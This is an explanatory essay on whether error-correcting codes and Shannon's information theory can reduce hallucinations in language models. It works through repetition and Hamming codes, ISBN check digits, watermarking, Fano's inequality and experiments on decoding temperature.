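# Can error correction remove hallucination? Information theory and the output of language models

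## What do error-correcting codes do, and what does a language model do?

An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to a message so that a receiver can recover the message even after noise has altered some of the symbols. Disk drives, CDs and space probes all depend on such codes. A language model writes text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next piece of text is and picking one. Language models sometimes produce statements that read well but are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Since codes can make very reliable storage out of unreliable parts, could some form of redundancy also make a model's output more reliable?

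### Shannon's scheme

The mathematician Claude Shannon laid the foundations of the theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), where he took the basic problem to be reproducing at one point a message selected at another. His scheme has five parts. An information source produces the message. A transmitter, which engineers now usually call the encoder, turns the message into a signal that suits the channel. The channel carries the signal, and may be a pair of wires, a band of radio frequencies or a beam of light. A receiver, or decoder, reconstructs the message from whatever arrives, and the destination is the person or thing the message is for.

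Noise usually enters through the channel. A noisy channel is anything that takes an input and returns a randomly altered version of it, even if the input doesn't travel anywhere. For example, MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, points out that a disk drive is a channel between the time data is written and the time it is read.

Shannon granted that messages often have meaning, but he left it out of his theory because the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer has to design a system that works for every message in a set of possible messages, because nobody knows at the time of design which one will be chosen. Weaver wrote in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a message loaded with meaning and a message of pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent as regards information. In this theory, a received message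 is correct if it is identical to what the source produced, so a perfect code delivers a false statement unchanged.

### Three copies and a vote

The simplest useful code sends every bit three times. It encodes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and these redundant forms are called codewords. MacKay analyzes this repetition code on a channel that flips each bit independently with probability f = 0.1. The decoder takes the received bits three at a time and chooses the majority value, so it decodes 010 as 0.

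The vote fails when noise flips at least two of the three copies. Exactly two flips can happen in three ways, each with probability f²(1 − f), and three flips have probability f³:

error after voting = 3f²(1 − f) + f³ = 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028

The error rate has fallen from one in ten to roughly one in thirty-six, but the channel now carries one bit of message for every three bits sent, a rate of 1/3.

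Majority voting on this channel follows from Bayes' theorem. Each received bit shifts the odds between the two possible messages by a factor of (1 − f)/f, which is 9 here. A two-to-one vote therefore gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the winner, and a unanimous vote gives 729 to 1. The derivation assumes that 0 and 1 were equally likely to be sent, that noise affects each copy independently, and that f is below one half. If the noise always flips all three copies together, and does so 10% of the time, the vote is also wrong 10% of the time and the extra copies don't help. If f is 0.6, the vote is wrong with probability 0.648, which is worse than reading one bit. Independence and an error rate below one half also matter when voting on a model's answers.

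### Distance, errors and erasures

The number of errors a code can detect or correct depends on how far apart its codewords are. The minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which any two codewords differ. MIT's lecture notes *Coping with Bit Errors using Error Correction Codes* (2012) explain this with small examples. With the codewords 00 and 11, d is 2. If 01 arrives, the receiver can tell that an error occurred, but not whether 00 or 11 was sent, because 01 is one flip away from both. With 000 and 111, d is 3, and a codeword with one flipped bit is still closer to the original than to the other codeword.

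A code of minimum distance d corrects any pattern of up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, and detects any pattern of up to d − 1. To see why it can correct that many, suppose noise flips t symbols. The received string is then at distance t from the true codeword. Every other codeword is at least d away from the true one, so it is at least d − t away from the received string. The true codeword is the nearest as long as t is smaller than d − t, and a decoder that picks the nearest codeword will find it.

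Erasures are easier to repair than silent errors because the receiver can see which symbols are missing. A code can fill in up to d − 1 erasures, about twice the number of silent errors it can correct. Any two codewords differ in at least d places, so after d − 1 erasures they still differ in at least one of the remaining places, and only one codeword fits the symbols that are left. Suppose the sender transmits 111 and noise ruins the last two bits. If those bits are erased, the receiver gets 1?? and can recover 111, the only codeword that fits. If they are flipped, the receiver gets 100, and the majority vote wrongly returns 0. This difference is one reason it matters whether a language model can leave an answer out instead of giving a wrong one.

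Good codes gain distance with fewer added bits than copying requires. The (7, 4) Hamming code adds three check bits to four message bits. Each check bit records whether the number of 1s among three particular message bits is odd or even. The message 1000 becomes 1000101. If noise flips the second bit, the decoder receives 1100101 and recomputes the checks. The first and second checks fail, and the third holds. Only the second bit is included in both failed checks but not in the third, so the decoder flips it back.

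If two bits in the block flip, the same procedure fails. The failed checks point to a third bit that was correct, and the decoder flips it too. The result has three errors but is still a valid codeword. In this code, every string of seven bits is either a codeword or one flip away from one, so the decoder always returns a codeword, and its output doesn't show when the correction was wrong.

| Code | Bits sent per message bit | Minimum distance | Errors corrected per block | Message bits wrong after decoding, at 10% flips |
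|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Threefold repetition | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Fivefold repetition | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.9% |
| (7, 4) Hamming | 1.75 | 3 | 1 | about 7% |

### The channel coding theorem

More copies reduce the error rate further. A saleable disk drive needs an error rate of roughly one in 10¹⁵ bits. MacKay calculates that a repetition code would need about sixty copies of every bit to reach that rate on a channel that flips 10% of bits. Before 1948, engineers widely believed that an error rate near zero required a transmission rate near zero.

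Shannon proved that it does not. Every noisy channel has a capacity, a definite number of bits per use. At any rate below capacity there are codes that make the probability of error as small as anyone likes, and the rate does not have to fall any further as the demands go up. Above capacity no code can do this, and the excess comes back as uncertainty at the receiving end. For a channel that flips bits with probability f, the capacity is

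C = 1 − [f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f))]

which at f = 0.1 comes to about 0.53 bits per use. One half is less than 0.53, so in principle two noisy drives can do the work of the sixty.

Shannon's theorem concerns long blocks, and the necessary block might be larger than a one-gigabyte drive. In that case, MacKay notes, two noisy terabyte drives would make one good terabyte drive. Shannon showed that a code picked at random from a suitable set will almost certainly work, but he did not supply a specific code, and his result is little help in building a decoder. *Information is noisy*, a popular account from Plus, describes much of the research since then as the search for explicit codes that come close to Shannon's limit and that a machine can decode efficiently.

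### Measuring information

The theorem depends on a way of measuring information that several of the arguments about language models also use. The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty of a random choice, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

The mutual information between two variables is the uncertainty about one, measured in bits, minus the uncertainty that remains once the other is known. Shannon gave the example of a source that sends 1,000 random bits a second through a channel that gets 1 in 100 wrong. The channel delivers 919 bits of information a second, rather than 990, because the recipient doesn't know which bits are wrong, and that uncertainty amounts to 81 bits a second. Counting the correct bits can overstate the information received. If the output has nothing to do with the input, half the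 bits still match by chance, but the recipient learns nothing about the input and could do equally well by flipping a coin.

To interpret the missing 81 bits, Shannon imagined an observer who sees both what goes into the channel and what comes out, and who sends corrections to the receiver over a separate line. He proved that 81 bits a second is the smallest capacity that lets this line repair all but a tiny fraction of the errors. The receiver has to get the information removed by the noise from a source that still has it.

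KL divergence measures, in bits, how distinguishable one probability distribution is from another. If a coin is fair but a forecaster believes it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence of the forecast from the truth is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits per toss. Storing the results in a code designed around the forecast would take that many extra bits per toss. The measure is not symmetric. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the forecaster thinks it is fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits. It is infinite whenever the forecast gives probability zero to something that can happen.

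The data-processing inequality is the theorem that a procedure with access only to the data a message produces cannot output more information about the message than those data contain. The vote in the threefold repetition code obeys this theorem, although it may seem to add information. On the 10% channel, the three received bits together contain about 0.86 bits of information about the bit the sender chose, and the result of the vote contains about 0.82. The vote loses a little because it discards whether the copies were unanimous. It is useful because it turns three ambiguous symbols into one answer. All the information in that answer was already in the received bits because the encoder had put it in three times.

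Rate-distortion theory gives the minimum number of bits needed to store data when a given amount of error is allowed. Suppose someone wants to record 1,000 fair coin tosses and can accept 100 wrong entries. A crude method is to store 800 tosses and guess the other 200, about half of which will be right. For long records, about 0.53 bits per toss are enough, or about 530 bits here, if the errors can fall anywhere. (The number is the same as the capacity of the 10% channel because the formula is the same.) This saving requires giving up the knowledge of which entries are wrong.

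### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. During training, it receives a stretch of real text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a token with probability one half and about 10 bits for a token with probability one in a thousand. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty on that text slightly, then repeats the process with more text.

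Averaged over all text of that kind, the penalty equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the text's. Training cannot change the entropy, which is a property of the text, so it can lower the penalty only by reducing the divergence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the base model, which this stage produces, as an approximation to the distribution of its training text. The penalty depends on which token came next and not on whether the sentence was true, although a model trained on mostly true text will learn much that is true.

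Shannon described an information source as something that picks symbols one after another, with probabilities that depend on the preceding symbols, and he used tables and books to generate imitation English this way. When each letter depended only on the letter before it, the result was gibberish. When each word depended on the word before it, he got phrases such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable. A modern language model has the same form, but it conditions on thousands of preceding tokens instead of one word. In Shannon's diagram, it belongs in the first box, with the information source.

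A model of text can be used to answer questions because any probability distribution over whole texts also determines a distribution over the continuations of a given beginning, in this case the user's prompt. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one using some rule, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Developers usually train the base model further so that its continuations are helpful replies, but the resulting system still produces text by the same loop.

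The rule for picking the next token can be random. In plain sampling, a token with probability 0.3 has a 30% chance of being picked. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. The model first gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of the score divided by the temperature. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, or temperature zero, and it removes chance from the choice of tokens.

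Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, while B has one continuation that follows it with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an answer with probability 0.06, but the best answer that starts with B has probability 0.36.

The word "decoding" is confusing here because it has two meanings. In coding theory it means inferring from a damaged string which codeword entered the channel, while in work on language models it means choosing a text from a distribution. A greedy decoder, for example, has no received string from which to infer what a sender transmitted.

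### Hallucination and arbitrary facts

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. A misspelled greeting is an error but not a hallucination, because it contains no false statement. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for any output that the training data or the prompt does not support. The difference between these definitions matters less when the training data are all true, because true data cannot support a false statement of fact.

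In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model they considered state of the art, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular systems for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title that was credible for a computer scientist but wrong.

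A birthday is an arbitrary fact that nobody can infer from other facts, so a person or a machine must either store it or look it up. Picking one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, and knowing a person's profession, parents or place of birth barely reduces that. Some hallucinations concern answers that, unlike a birthday, can be worked out from the question. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The right answer is 1, which a reliable method of counting would have found.

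Voting works in a repetition code because the three received bits all come from a single bit that a sender chose, and the decoder finds the choice that best explains what arrived. Shannon's observer, too, could supply corrections only by looking at the original. The three dates in the birthday case look rather like the three received bits, but each date is already well formed, so no failed check points to the damage. If we collected more dates and took a vote, it is also not obvious which original a decoder should recover or an observer should look at: the true date, some sentence in the training text, or the distribution from which the program drew the answer.

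## Is there a message in a language model's output for a code to protect?

Two groups of researchers have used Shannon's diagram to describe language models, and each specifies an original message for the decoder to recover. One group says the message is any acceptable answer to the question, and the other says it is an ideal answer made up of true facts. Neither proposal includes anyone who has the right answer and encodes it before the model writes.

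### Two ways to draw the channel

In *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024) study systems in which a generator, such as a language model, produces several candidate answers and a reranker returns the one it ranks first. They imagine a sender who transmits N acceptable answers in parallel through N noisy channels. The noise makes some of the answers unacceptable, and the reranker acts as the decoder by choosing one of the N it receives.

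The sender and the transmitted answers are imaginary, though the candidates and the reranker exist and researchers can measure how often a candidate is unacceptable. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the channel noise as a way to conceptualize the generator's imperfections. Their calculations use only the probability ε that a candidate is unacceptable, so they don't depend on the imagined originals. For example, if candidates fail independently and the reranker always finds an acceptable one when there is one, the system fails only when all N candidates are unacceptable, which has probability εᴺ.

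In this model, the receiver succeeds if it outputs any acceptable answer, even one the imagined sender did not transmit, whereas a disk drive has to return the file the user saved. This standard suits translation, where a paraphrase of a correct sentence is still correct, and programming, where different programs can do the same job. In the experiments, a program was acceptable if it gave the right results on three test cases, and a translation if it scored at least 0.85 on COMET-22, an automatic measure of quality. The researchers had these tests in advance, but used them to grade what the model had written.

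Farinhas and colleagues compare their system to a repetition code, which they call naive and inefficient, and ask whether better codes could inspire better systems. But even a repetition code can recover a message when every copy is wrong, which a reranker cannot do. Suppose a sender transmits 1011 three times and the receiver gets 0011, 1111 and 1010. A vote on each position gives 1011, whereas a reranker has to return one of the three strings. (Some translation methods recombine parts of several candidates, which comes closer to voting.) A better code, such as the Hamming code, is even harder to imitate. Its check bits would have to be computed from the answer, which nobody has yet, and asking a model for another candidate only repeats the noisy step.

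*SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the message as the set of all true facts about the person or thing the user asks about. The codeword is an ideal answer made only of such facts, for example "Einstein was born in Germany and published the theory of relativity." The model's writing process is the channel that distorts this answer. The decoder is the SERC procedure, which checks the model's text against documents from a web search and rewrites it.

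| Part of Shannon's scheme | Farinhas and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Any acceptable answer | All true facts about the subject |
| What enters the channel | N acceptable answers | One ideal answer |
| Channel | The generator's imperfections | The model's writing process |
| What comes out | N candidate answers | The model's first answer |
| Decoder | The reranker | SERC, using retrieved documents |

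The facts in the second mapping are real, but the model received only a question, not an ideal answer made from those facts. Kim and colleagues call the set of true answers unobservable and use the retrieved documents in its place. The documents therefore have much the same role as Shannon's observer, who had access to the original.

The noise is also hard to identify. Kim and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so the errors did not come from a random choice of tokens. In one case, the first answer described Fernando da Costa Novaes, a Brazilian ornithologist, as a footballer who played in attacking midfield. This reads more like an intact biography of a different man than a damaged biography of an ornithologist.

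### Truth has no minimum distance

To correct a model's answer by moving it to the nearest codeword, we would need to know which sentences count as codewords.

If a model writes that Kalai's birthday is 3 July, changing the 3 to a 4 alters one token and gives another well-formed sentence. A decoder without the correct birthday has to accept the sentence with any day of the year as a possible codeword. Some of these versions differ in only one position, so the minimum distance of the set is 1. By the formulas for codes, the decoder can correct (1 − 1)/2 = 0 errors and detect 1 − 1 = 0.

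We could instead give the decoder a complete list of true sentences and count only those as codewords. It would then detect the wrong date, but the nearest true sentence might answer a different question. Replacing Kalai's name with the name of someone born on 3 July makes the sentence true, and so does inserting the word "not". To get the right date, the decoder would have to keep the name fixed and look up the date in the list, which doesn't use the distance between sentences.

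Measuring distance by meaning instead of by tokens doesn't help, because 3 July and 4 July are also close in meaning. The 365 dates could be given long codewords that lie far apart, as an engineer does before sending data over a bad line, but choosing the right codeword for Kalai's birthday requires already knowing the date.

### What a check digit catches

Book numbers show how much protection a little added distance gives. A modern International Standard Book Number, or ISBN, has thirteen digits, the last of which is a check digit. Under the rule in the International ISBN Agency's *ISBN International Users Manual* (2018), the first twelve digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3 and the results are added. The check digit brings this total to a multiple of 10.

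The ISBN 978-0-306-40615-7 belongs to a textbook, *Error-correction coding for digital communications* by Clark and Cain (1981). Its weighted sum is

9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 = 93

so the check digit is 7, which brings the total to 100. If a typist enters 5 in place of the 4, the total becomes 103 and the number fails the check. The same happens with every other single wrong digit. Such a mistake changes a digit by some amount between 1 and 9, and so changes the total by that amount or by three times that amount, neither of which can be a multiple of 10.

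The check does not show which digit is wrong. When the total is 103, changing any one of the thirteen digits to a particular value would make the number valid again, but only one of those thirteen changes restores the original. In coding theory terms, the code has a minimum distance of 2, so it can detect a single error but not correct it. It also misses some common slips. According to MathWorld, it does not detect a swap of two adjacent digits that differ by 5. This ISBN has a 6 next to a 1, and swapping them gives 978-0-306-40165-7, which passes the check.

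Suppose someone asks a model for the ISBN of Clark and Cain's book, and it answers 978-3-319-51102-3. The weighted sum of the first twelve digits is 87 and the check digit is 3, so the number is valid. But it belongs to *Error-Correction Coding and Decoding* by Tomlinson, Tjhai and colleagues (2017), a different book with a similar title. The answer is wrong even though it is a valid codeword. We would have to consult a catalogue to find the mistake, because the check digit depends only on the other twelve digits and not on which book the number identifies.

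Check digits have caught some invented references all the same. In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, Schindler describes a tool he wrote to find broken ISBNs in the encyclopedia. He expected mostly typing errors, but he also found passages written by language models, because models "(for now)" often get the check digit wrong. Even a model that picked the last digit at random would pass one time in ten. The rule is simple arithmetic, and a model that applied it correctly would pass every time, even if it had made up the other twelve digits. Schindler's tool would then miss these passages, though their references would still be false.

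### The redundancy of English

Ordinary text contains redundancy that nobody added on purpose. If a letter is missing from a word, a reader can usually supply it. Jiang, Li and Bruck, in *Error Correction through Language Processing*, tested how much damage this redundancy can repair.

They took a paragraph by Shannon and compressed it with a Huffman code, which gives common characters short strings of bits and rare ones longer strings. Then they flipped 1% of the bits at random and decompressed the result. "The fundamental problem" came out as "The fuidamental proc nra", and fifteen passages were unreadable. For each of these they tried flipping one bit, then two, and so on, and kept only the results whose words all appear at least 500 times in Wikipedia. One passage of 138 bits contained three errors. Of the 438,128 ways to flip up to three of its bits, four produced text that passed the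 filter, and only one of those, "the actual message is one selected", made sense in context. A human reader could pick out the right repair for all fifteen passages, without any added check bits.

Jiang and colleagues then automated the search for words and combined it with an ordinary code, which adds 281 check bits to each block of 4,095 bits of compressed text. They tested 1,000 blocks at each error rate. When noise flipped 0.6% of the bits, the code alone recovered 2.9% of the blocks, while the code and the word search together recovered 94.2%.

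This works because words are rare among strings of letters. There are about 209 billion strings of eight letters, but the Wikipedia text that Jiang and colleagues used to build their dictionary contained little more than a million distinct words of any length. English spelling is therefore, in effect, a code with a large distance between long codewords. Damage to a long word nearly always produces a non-word, and usually only one real word is close to it. Jiang and colleagues show that confidence in a recognized word approaches certainty exponentially fast as the word gets longer.

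Changing a digit in a date often produces another valid date. If noise turns 3 July into 8 July, neither spelling nor grammar shows that the original was the 3rd. Redundancy is the difference between the maximum uncertainty something could have and its actual uncertainty. For anyone who hasn't stored a stranger's birthday, its uncertainty is close to the maximum of 8.5 bits, so it has almost no redundancy that could be used to correct an error.

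Some facts constrain each other. If a biography dates its subject's graduation before her birth, a reader can tell that something is wrong without looking anything up, and may be able to work out which date to doubt. Redundancy between facts can expose an error in a fact that others determine or limit, but it is little help in detecting an error in an arbitrary fact.

Jiang and colleagues also had an original to recover, since their goal was to restore the paragraph Shannon had written. A hallucination is usually fluent already, so a decoder that looks for the nearest good English would return it unchanged.

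### Watermarks

A language model's output can contain a message protected by an error-correcting code if the text is watermarked. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognize text from a particular model. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe one that uses such a code in *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes*. Their program represents each token as a string of bits, typically 16 to 18, so the model in effect generates one bit at a time. The program derives a short message from the preceding tokens and a random string, then encodes it as a codeword. Each bit of the codeword influences the random draw of one bit of text.

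Suppose the model gives the next bit a 70% chance of being 1. If the codeword bit is 1, the program always writes 1. If the codeword bit is 0, the program writes 1 with probability 40%. Codeword bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so the overall chance of a 1 is still 70%, and the model's distribution for the next token doesn't change. But the bit of text now matches the codeword bit 80% of the time. In general, if the model gives a 1 the probability q, then

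probability of a match = 1 − |½ − q|

The match rate is 100% when q is one half. When q is 0 or 1, the model leaves no choice, and the match rate falls to the 50% expected by chance.

The detector recomputes the message from the earlier tokens, decodes the bits that follow, and counts how many bits match. About half match in ordinary text, and more match in watermarked text. This scheme has all the parts of Shannon's model. The program fixes the codeword before it writes the text, the draw distorts the codeword with a known probability, and the distance between codewords lets the decoder correct the errors if there are not too many. Chao and colleagues derive the message from the preceding text, but they mention another scheme that embeds a chosen string, such as a user ID.

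In *DHMARK*, Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026) treat text generation as a noisy channel. A model provider signs a short payload and enters it in a registry. The program expands the payload into many one-bit equations, and each token it writes counts as a vote on one of them. A verifier adds up the votes and tests whether they support a signed record in the registry, which is easier than reading the whole payload without error. With a 32-bit payload and 30 prompts per setting, the verifier accepted at least 96.7% of the texts under each of eight kinds of editing and reuse. It rejected every text without a watermark and every text checked against the wrong context.

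These watermarks identify where a text came from and give no evidence that it is true. Fu and colleagues add that a valid watermark does not even show that the whole document is authentic, since anyone can paste a watermarked passage into another text. In the scheme of Chao and colleagues, the signal is strongest where the model spreads its probability over many options and weakest where one answer has nearly all of it. A wrong birthday may therefore carry the signal better than a well-known fact, because the model might spread its probability over many dates when it has not learned the right one. Someone who knew the right birthday could embed it as the payload, but could just as easily state it in the text.

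### Calling the model a channel anyway

A defender of the channel picture can reply that these requirements are too strict. In mathematics, a channel is just a conditional distribution, a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. The definition doesn't require an encoder, a wire, or a person with something to send. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to every prompt, so it is a channel.

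That is correct, but many other things are channels by the same definition. A die with 365 sides, one for each day of the year, is a channel whose input is Kalai's birthday and whose output is the side that lands face up. The conditional distribution exists, but it is the same for every input, so the capacity is zero. We therefore learn little from calling something a channel until we know how much information the output contains about the input.

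We also have to choose the input. If it is the prompt, decoding means working out the question from the answer. A decoder could do this perfectly from the sentence "Kalai's birthday is 3 July", because a false answer identifies the question as well as a true one does. But a user who wants the birthday needs an answer that carries information about the actual date.

Ali (2026), in *Semantic Thermodynamics of Transformer Architectures*, a preprint without peer review, takes the fact as the input and considers a chain that runs from fact to prompt to output. Suppose there are M equally likely possibilities, and let I be the mutual information between the fact and the answer. The probabilities here refer to a collection of people about whom someone might ask, because any one person's birthday is fixed. After seeing the answer, an observer still has log₂ M − I bits of uncertainty about the fact.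 The observer could remove it by learning whether the answer is wrong, which takes at most 1 bit, and then, in the cases where it is wrong, learning the right answer, which takes at most log₂ M bits. The remaining uncertainty therefore cannot exceed 1 + (error rate) × log₂ M, and rearranging gives a form of a standard result called Fano's inequality:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

For birthdays, log₂ M is about 8.5. If the answers contain no information about the dates, at least 88% of them must be wrong. A blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose. If the answers contain 4 bits, at least 41% must be wrong. Above about 7.5 bits, the bound is zero.

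The channel description gives a useful bound that holds for any later processing of the answer. By the data-processing inequality, no such processing can increase the mutual information I.

The chain from fact to prompt to output does not fit a closed-book question, though. The words "When is Kalai's birthday?" are the same whatever the date is, so the prompt contains no information about it. If the prompt were the only route from fact to output, a model could get a birthday right only by luck. Models can answer such questions about famous people because the dates appeared in their training text. Ali acknowledges that the chain can fail in this setting and proposes a broader version with a second route from fact to output, through what the model has stored.

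Even with the second route added, the description gives a limit on reliability but no code for approaching it. Shannon's theorem assumes a sender who can choose what enters the channel and spread each message over many uses of it. On the route through the model's memory, the training text is the input, and its writers chose their words before the user asked anything. If the user asks again, the program computes another answer from the same weights.

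Ali also writes the output as a function of the prompt and a separate random variable, which represents, among other things, chance in the choice of tokens. With greedy decoding and no other source of chance, this variable is constant. The same prompt then always produces the same answer, so an error in the birthday is repeated every time.

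## How much false output comes from random sampling?

Some false answers come from random sampling, but in many other cases the false answer is the one the model rates most probable. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would remove hallucinations if random sampling were their only cause. In experiments with recent models, it makes little difference compared with sampling at ordinary temperatures.

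### Unlucky draws and wrong top answers

This example uses invented probabilities and, to keep the arithmetic simple, treats each answer as a single token. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model assigns 80% to Canberra, 15% to Sydney and 5% to Melbourne. Asked for the capital of Turkey, it assigns 60% to Istanbul, 35% to Ankara and 5% to Izmir.

Plain sampling gets the capital of Australia wrong 20% of the time. Greedy decoding removes this sampling error because the most probable answer is correct. For Turkey, the most probable answer is Istanbul, which is wrong, so greedy decoding gives it every time. Sampling still gives the correct answer, Ankara, about a third of the time.

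Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them all to add up to 100%. For the two invented questions, this gives:

| Temperature | Chance of answering Canberra | Chance of answering Ankara |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 25% |
| 1 | 80% | 35% |
| 2 | 59% | 37% |

Average accuracy can therefore hide many sampling errors. On a test with seven questions like the Australian one and four like the Turkish one, sampling gets 7 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.35 = 7 right on average. Greedy decoding also gets 7 right, because it gains an average of 1.4 correct answers on the Australian questions and loses the same number on the Turkish ones.

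Greedy decoding has an advantage if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given probability p are right a fraction p of the time. If a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% to three possible answers on each of many questions, its top answer is right 80% of the time. A sampled answer is right only 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 66.5% of the time. Greedy decoding would still be wrong on 20% of these questions. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about images, includes a proof that greedy decoding is the best strategy under a calibration condition. The researchers also examined 177 cases in which the greedy answer was right and a sampled one was wrong. In one of them, the greedy answer was 2.6 and the sampled answer was 26000.

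### The three birthdays

The three different wrong dates in the birthday test of Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model spread its probability over many guesses, with little on any one. If one date had a probability of 90%, at least two of three independent draws would match about 97% of the time. Three draws are too few to show how evenly the probability was spread.

Suppose the first of the three dates, 3 July, had a probability of 2% and every other date had less (again, these numbers are invented). Greedy decoding would give this wrong date every time, and a user who asked three times might find the agreement reassuring. Across many people whose birthdays the model has not learned, the most probable date would be right about once in 365 times, no better than a random draw.

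In practice, temperature zero does not guarantee the same output each time. Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025), in *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection*, repeatedly asked GPT-4 to repair the same faulty programs. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the repairs at temperature zero had an average similarity of 0.91 for one program and 0.40 for another. The researchers cite earlier work that attributes such differences to other sources of randomness in the software that runs the model.

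### Experiments with temperature

Kim and colleagues measured how many errors remain when a model writes short biographies at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token. They used FActScore, which splits a text into individual claims and reports the fraction that a reference source supports. Before any correction, Llama-3-8B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.49, so 40% and 51% of their claims were unsupported even without random sampling. Both models are small and no longer recent.

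*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing the same model at two temperatures. It uses 1,094 closed-book questions about obscure facts on which reliable sources disagree. For example, sources give Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 or 27 August 1910, and a complete answer mentions both. An answer fails if it includes neither accepted value or endorses a wrong one.

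| Model | Failed answers at temperature 1 | Failed answers at temperature 0 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.8% | 26.7% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.0% | 22.7% | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 23.0% | −1.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.5% | 30.4% | +0.9 |

The share of complete answers changed by less than half a point in every model, and none of those changes was statistically significant. Failed answers include admissions of ignorance and runs that produced no usable output, so the table overstates the rate of hallucination. It is still good evidence that sampling was not the main problem, because otherwise the failure rate at temperature zero would have been far lower. However, the table can't rule out that unlucky draws and lucky hits cancelled out, as in the invented test above.

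Temperature also made little difference when models were given the relevant text. In *MemoReason* (2026), which tests reasoning over supplied text, OLMo-3-7B answered 69.7% of factual questions correctly at temperature 0, 69.4% at 0.5 and 68.8% at 1.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models at four temperatures. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, generated the documents from a database, so he knew the right answer to every question. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication. Even at its best temperature, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of these questions.

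Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60%, but one of the three higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. This seems too strong. If temperature had no effect, one of the higher settings would have the lowest fabrication rate about 75% of the time. Temperature zero had the lowest rate in 47% of combinations, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The effects of temperature were also small. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models was more than 70 points.

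High temperatures cause many errors. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, selected 1,000 closed-book questions per dataset that a model answered correctly at temperature zero (greedy decoding). They then asked each question ten times at every temperature setting from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose in all five models and on all three datasets, and small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. These new errors came from sampling, since greedy decoding had answered every selected question correctly. The experiment can't measure how many errors greedy decoding makes, or how often sampling would have corrected one, because it excluded the questions that greedy decoding got wrong.

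The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling as factors that can increase hallucination, because they concentrate probability on a false answer when it is already the most likely one. This effect occurs in the Turkish example, but Pan and Roig's experiments don't support it as a general rule.

### Using the spread of answers as a warning

Random sampling can help detect guesses. If a question has a single answer and repeated samples disagree, at most one of the answers can be right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

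*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes one version of the procedure. The program samples five answers to the same question. A second model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. For the Australian question, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" would go in the same group. If a fraction p of the answers falls into a group, that group contributes p log₂(1/p) bits, and the total over all groups is the semantic entropy. The program flags the answer if this entropy is above a threshold.

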